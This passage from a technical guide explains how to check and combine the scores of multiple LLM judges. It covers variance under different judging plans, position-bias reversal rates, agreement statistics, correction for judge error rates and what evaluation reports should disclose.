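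For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on MT-Bench, the answer variance was 0.266, the judge variance 0.947 and the residual variance 1.486. With 80 questions and five judgments per question, *n* × *B* is 400. Taking turns therefore gives a variance of (0.266 + 1.486) / 400, or 0.0044. The last column of the table shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the one in the full pool's ranking, when Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from the scores of all five authors:

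| Plan | Variance of Qwen's average | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.9514 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.0067 | 32.8% |
| All five judges on each answer | 0.0070 | 27.2% |
| Judges take turns | 0.0044 | 20.0% |

A single judge does badly because its differences from the other judges never average out. Even with 50 judgments per question, the first-place model differed about half the time under a single judge, but only 0.2% of the time when the judges took turns. On the mental-health test MindEval, the rate was 20% for a single judge and zero for the other three plans, even with only five judgments per question.

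These rates measure agreement with the pool's own ranking, so a plan could score perfectly and still reproduce the pool's mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the work of writing answers. Taking turns needed five new answers per question, compared with one when all five judges scored the same answer. On MindEval each answer is a whole simulated therapy session, so writing more of them could take more work than judging them. Taking turns also helps less with authors whose answers hardly vary. On MT-Bench, the estimated answer variance for Gemini and Claude was zero, so the two plans are equally precise for them.

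Taking turns keeps differences in judges' severity from favoring any author, because every author faces the same mix of judges. The judges don't need equal turns. A developer could give a strong judge half of the turns, as long as it judges half of each author's answers. But if judges skip their own answers, the authors no longer face the same mix, and the developer has to correct for severity again.

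Affinity doesn't cancel in this way. If one of five judges adds a point to its own answers, that model's average rises by a fifth of a point whether the judges take turns or all score every answer.

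## How to check that the judges are reliable

Every way of combining scores relies on the judges noticing differences in quality. A developer can test whether they do, first with the scores already collected, then with extra judgments or human labels. It is best to set the pass marks for these checks before looking at the ranking, because it is tempting to fault a judge that ranks a favourite model low.

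### Unreadable replies and bunched scores

A program usually reads the judges' replies, so the first check is to count the replies it can't read. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) required each judge to reply with only the verdict, in a strict format. Devstral Small 2 added formatting marks to 211 of its 612 replies, so the researchers left out its results.

A program that guesses when it can't read a judge's reply does more harm, because the guess looks like a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Whenever their program couldn't read a reply in the first round, it recorded a vote for the first answer. One pair's accuracy rose by 32 points during the debate, but the researchers hadn't recorded how many replies the program failed to read, so they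 couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

The developer can then check how widely each judge spreads its scores. As a rule of thumb, the developer can drop a judge that puts more than about 80% of its scores on two neighbouring values while the other judges spread their scores for the same answers more widely. Such bunching can distort results. In the story-ingredient experiment of Chae and colleagues, two judges that bunched their scores this much accounted for nearly all of the pool's apparent self-preference.

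Comparing a judge with other judges matters because even a good judge will bunch its scores when the answers are about equally good. A judge that uses only two scores, such as 7 and 8, may still be worth keeping if the other judges clearly prefer the answers it gave an 8, because it then works as a pass-or-fail judge.

In pairwise comparison, the equivalent fault is to call nearly everything a tie. Awuni and colleagues tried Falcon 40B as a fifth judge and dropped it, partly because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons, compared with an average of 3.4% for the four judges they kept. They set this criterion before calculating any family preference, so those results can't have influenced their decision to drop Falcon.

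### Repeating a judgment

The next check is to give a judge the same answer several times, each in a new session, and see how much its scores vary. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Google recommended this in October 2026 as the first part of a three-part audit. Google takes large swings as a sign that the scoring criteria are too vague. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) measures this consistency with McDonald's omega, a statistic that psychologists use to test whether the parts of a questionnaire measure the same thing.

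Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. This alone does not make verdicts reproducible, as Tamba (2026) argues for safety evaluations in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*.

Repeating the whole assessment, including generating the answers, can also be worthwhile. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, reran part of a study from identical inputs for $1.19. The main conclusions held, but the smallest effect the study could detect grew by 44%. A margin of error from a single run can therefore be too narrow.

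A judge can pass the repetition test and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistake every time. Yang, Hou and Yang ran judges repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer often looks more appealing. The errors of Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between runs. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

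### Swapping the order

In pairwise comparison, the developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often it picks a different winner. Awuni and colleagues worked out how high this *reversal rate* could be from noise alone.

Suppose that a judge has a stable preference for answer X over answer Y, but is noisy, so it picks X with probability *p* each time, regardless of the order. It reverses if it picks X first and then Y, which has probability *p* × (1 − *p*), or Y first and then X, which has the same probability. So:

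**reversal rate from noise = 2 × p × (1 − p)**

The chance of a reversal is highest, at 0.5, when *p* is 0.5. A noisy judge therefore reverses at most half the time on average, even if *p* differs between pairs.

Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. It names different winners if it picks the first position both times or the second position both times:

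**reversal rate from position = q² + (1 − q)²**

This is never below 0.5, and it reaches 1 for a judge that always picks the first answer.

The four judges of Awuni and colleagues reversed on 55.4% of pairs overall, so noise alone can't explain their verdicts. The separate rates show where the problem lies:

| Judge | Reversal rate | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.8% | Picking the first answer about 88% of the time |
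| Yi | 53.4% | Picking the first answer about 63% of the time |
| Llama | 47.3% | Noise, or a milder position bias |
| Qwen | 42.1% | Noise, or a milder position bias |

Each judge saw 1,164 pairs, so chance would rarely push a rate more than about 3 points above 50%. Yi's rate is just over that limit, and Gemma's is far over it. The explanations for Gemma and Yi assume that they ignored the content completely, but they probably took some account of it.

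A judge can reverse on fewer than 50% of pairs and still be unreliable. If Qwen's 42.1% reversal rate were all noise, Qwen would pick the answer it prefers only about 70% of the time. A judge that picks its preferred answer 95% of the time would reverse on 9.5% of pairs.

To distinguish noise from position bias, the developer can also repeat some pairs in the same order. A judge that is noisy but has no position bias changes its verdict equally often whether or not the answers swap places. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time changes its verdict in 21% of same-order repeats but 79% of swaps. Same-order repeats alone are a weak test, because a judge that always picks the first answer would never change its verdict.

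### Pairs with a known verdict

A developer can learn more from pairs where the right verdict is known in advance. The easiest pair to make is two copies of the same answer, which a judge should call a tie. Usami and colleagues call a judge's false preferences on such pairs *dark current*, after the signal that remains in a light sensor when there is no light.

A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues add a second test using pairs in which one answer is better. They took 102 such pairs from a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, and showed each pair in both orders. They used two sets of instructions, and the stricter set told judges to declare a tie unless one answer had a clear advantage.

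| Judge | Instructions | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |

(One of Qwen2.5-32B's strict replies was unreadable.)

Neither judge showed a false preference on any of the identical pairs, under either set of instructions. In the second test, the strict instructions led Qwen2.5-32B to make 19 fewer wrong choices but also 48 fewer right ones. Whether the strict instructions are better depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie.

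A judge can also do well overall but be weak on one kind of question. On 485 other pairs, a version of Qwen3.5 with strict instructions was right 79.7% of the time, but only 37.7% on the 77 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. A developer should therefore check the results for each type of question, and use test pairs that resemble the questions in the assessment.

If no suitable benchmark exists, the developer can build the pairs. In an earlier version of their study, Usami and colleagues wrote a checklist of five required elements for each of ten tasks. They then made a series of answers, each containing everything in the previous one plus one more element, and kept the lengths similar. The answer with more elements is better by construction, so no human has to label the pairs. The series also shows how small a difference a judge can detect. With strict instructions,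 Qwen2.5-32B often rated answers one element apart as a tie, but still detected a difference of five.

Usami and colleagues propose publishing such results as a datasheet for each judge, like the one that comes with a measuring instrument. It would list the judge's false preferences, its position bias, the smallest difference it detects and how readily it declares a tie. The ladder is artificial, though, so a judge that counts checklist items well may still be poor at assessing an argument or a story.

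### Agreement between judges

To compare judges, the developer needs several of them to score the same answers. This already happens in a fully crossed design, where every judge scores every answer. If the judges take turns, the developer needs a sample of answers that all of them score.

The share of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading, because two judges that pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Verga and colleagues used to compare their jury with people, corrects for this:

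**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

If two judges each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or only 0.22.

The same problem arises when a developer compares a judge with people. If experts pass 90% of the test answers, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The second part of Google's guidance therefore recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

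Kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between 7 and 8 as to one between 1 and 10, so it suits verdicts better than scores. For scores, developers often use a correlation, which ignores whether one judge is harsher than another. Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.609 across the 66 pairs of their 12 judges, with large differences between pairs.

Disagreement between judges gives a lower limit on how often they are wrong. When two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be mistaken. If they disagree on 30% of answers, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average error rate is at least 15%.

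Agreement among judges doesn't put an upper limit on their error rate, because they can all make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges did. The third part of Google's guidance is to run at least two different models on the same output and watch for divergence, which can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This will catch a fault in one judge but not a fault they share. A developer should not automatically drop the judge that disagrees most with the rest, since it may be the only one that detected an error.

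### Comparing the pool with reference labels

Only reference labels can show whether the pool is right. Margalit and colleagues compared their pool's scores, without self-scores, with three kinds of label:

| Reference label | What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (264 questions) | 12 models' averages | 0.904 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test (611 problems) | 12 models' averages | 0.873 |
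| One person's ratings of answers to the models' own questions | 540 single answers | 0.520 |

The first two results show that the pool could identify which models were more accurate on questions with known answers. But these questions come from well-known public tests, and they would be easier to mark for judges whose training data included the answers.

The third result is closer to the pool's purpose, but it is much lower. Part of the drop comes from the data rather than the judges. An average over hundreds of questions is steadier than a score for one answer, so correlations between averages tend to be higher. The person's ratings also covered a narrow range. In the full set of 588 rated answers, 90.3% got at least 7 out of 10, which leaves little variation for the judges to match. The rater was one of the researchers, and nobody else rated the same answers.

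The judges probably also missed real errors. Of the 57 answers that the person rated below 7, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events. The judges had no web access, so they often could not check such claims.

A second rater would have helped to interpret the 0.520, because we can't expect a judge to agree with people much more than people agree with one another. Yang, Hou and Yang made this comparison on two datasets. On PandaLM, the best judge's kappa with people was 0.753, against 0.920 between people, so there was room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa with people was lower, at 0.620, but the kappa between people was only 0.562, so a better judge might not have scored higher.

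Human labels need checking too. Awuni and colleagues dropped one of their three human judges, who met all three of their exclusion criteria. That person reported high confidence on almost every pair, wrote no notes, and had a kappa below 0.2 with each of the others. The remaining two had a kappa of 0.482. On the pairs where they agreed, the pool of model judges matched them 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

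A judge can rank answers as people do and still exaggerate the differences, so a developer who reports how much better one model is should also compare the size of the gaps in the judge's ratings with those in people's ratings. Asjad had Claude Haiku 4.5 and one volunteer rate 20 pairs of code samples from 1 to 5. One sample in each pair came straight from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs code from a finished application, and the other was a language model's clearer version. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the clearer version. But the volunteer put the gap at 1.25 points and Haiku at 3.45, mainly because Haiku rated the original code much lower. With one volunteer and 20 pairs, it isn't clear which of them was closer to the truth.

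### Correcting for known error rates

If a judge marks answers as good or bad, and reference labels show how often it makes each kind of mistake, the developer can correct its pass rate. The formula reverses the one used earlier for a judge that misses many errors:

**share good = (share passed − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)**

If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 60% of an author's answers, the corrected share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

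Now suppose the judge also wrote some of the answers. Half of its answers are good, and it passes 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, so it passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, of its own work. Correcting with the error rates measured on other authors gives (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 67%, which makes the judge's model appear well ahead of an equally good author. Correcting with the right error rate, 50%, gives (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.40, or 50%, which is the true share of good answers.

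The developer therefore has to measure error rates separately for each author. In practice, the differences can be even larger than in this example, as Pombal and colleagues found when GPT-5 checked its own code.

Measuring the judge's error rates for each author requires labeling some of that author's answers, and those labels are enough to estimate how good the author is. If people label 100 of an author's answers and find that 50 are good, the estimate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the developer instead uses those labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates, then corrects the judge's pass rate on thousands of other answers, the margin is about 13 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because small errors in the two rates grow when the formula divides by 0.60.

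The developer can combine the two sources by fitting the share of good answers and both error rates to all the data at once. This reduces the margin to about 8 points, as if people had labelled 160 answers instead of 100. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves on this approach when labels are scarce by keeping each error rate within a range that the labelled answers make plausible, so the fit can't settle on an absurd value. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method.

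Correcting for bias with a few human labels can also reduce error more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, modelled each judge's bias using a small set of these labels. This method's largest error was smaller than the largest error of any voting method the researchers tried, including a simple majority. They found that a high Elo rating did not predict how well a model caught bad answers, so a developer can't estimate these error rates from a leaderboard.

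### How many labels a judge can save

In 2024, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, any such correction can at most halve the number of reference labels needed.

To see where the half comes from, suppose an author is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If it makes them by passing all 10 wrong answers, it has passed everything and its verdicts are useless. The most helpful judge with that accuracy would fail all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

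In that best case, the 80 answers that pass are all right, and the 20 that fail are half right and half wrong. Without the judge, each label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Once the developer takes the verdicts into account, only the answers that failed are uncertain, and the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. With a random sample of answers, about 56 labels then give the same precision as 100 would without the judge. If the author and the judge are both right 99% of the time, about 51 labels are enough. This number approaches 50 as they improve but never falls below it.

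The limit matters most for the strongest model in an assessment, because every other contestant is probably a less accurate judge of its work. It applies to a pool's combined verdict as well as to a single judge's. A pool that was more accurate than the model it was judging could save more labels, but pools whose members share mistakes are seldom much more accurate than their best member.

### When a judge changes

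All these results apply to one version of a judge. When its developer releases a new version, scores may change even if the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang tested two ways of upgrading a judge, by moving to larger Qwen3 models and by moving through four releases of MiniMax's M2. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges:

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
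| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge was better on two tests and no better on the others. The fall on Judge's Verdict could be chance, since that test had only 200 examples. Only the step from the 1.7B judge to the 4B judge gave a clear improvement, and only on the first two tests. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it. The MiniMax judges had less position bias than the smallest Qwen3 judge, but the newest still reversed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

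A developer who replaces a judge should repeat the checks and have both the old and new judges score a fixed set of old answers. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a change in score came from the model being assessed or from the judge. A judge can also change while keeping the same name. Usami and colleagues note that they used one judge through an online service and could confirm the name it reported, but not that the model behind it had stayed the same.

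### What to disclose

*LLJ Cards* (2026) offers a checklist for reports that rely on model judges. The checklist covers each judge's version, settings and date of access, the prompt's structure, the cost, and how the final score was calculated. It also covers whether the researchers tested the scores' validity and whether they present unaveraged results. Yang, Hou and Yang add that the number of judges is of little use unless readers also know how correlated the judges' errors are. Tamba recommends publishing the judges' disagreement next to the scores.

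For a blind assessment by a mixed pool, a report should include at least the following:

| What to disclose | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each judge's exact version, settings, prompt and date of access | Whether a later result is comparable |
| What the judges could see, and how often they could identify the author | How well the blinding worked |
| Judges left out, and when the developer set the rule for leaving them out | Whether the choice of judges could have favoured a model |
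| Numbers of unreadable replies and ties, and how the program handled them | Whether some verdicts were guesses by the program |
| Reversal rate for each judge | How much the order of answers mattered |
| Effective number of judges, and the ranking without each model family | How much the result depends on the make-up of the pool |
| Agreement with reference labels, by author and type of question | Where the pool is accurate, and for whom |
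| How far the human raters agreed with one another | How much agreement to expect from a judge |

The developer should also publish the individual judgments where possible, so that readers can recalculate most of these figures and try other ways of combining the scores. Awuni and colleagues have prepared all 9,312 of their judgments for release, with the prompts and the human labels.
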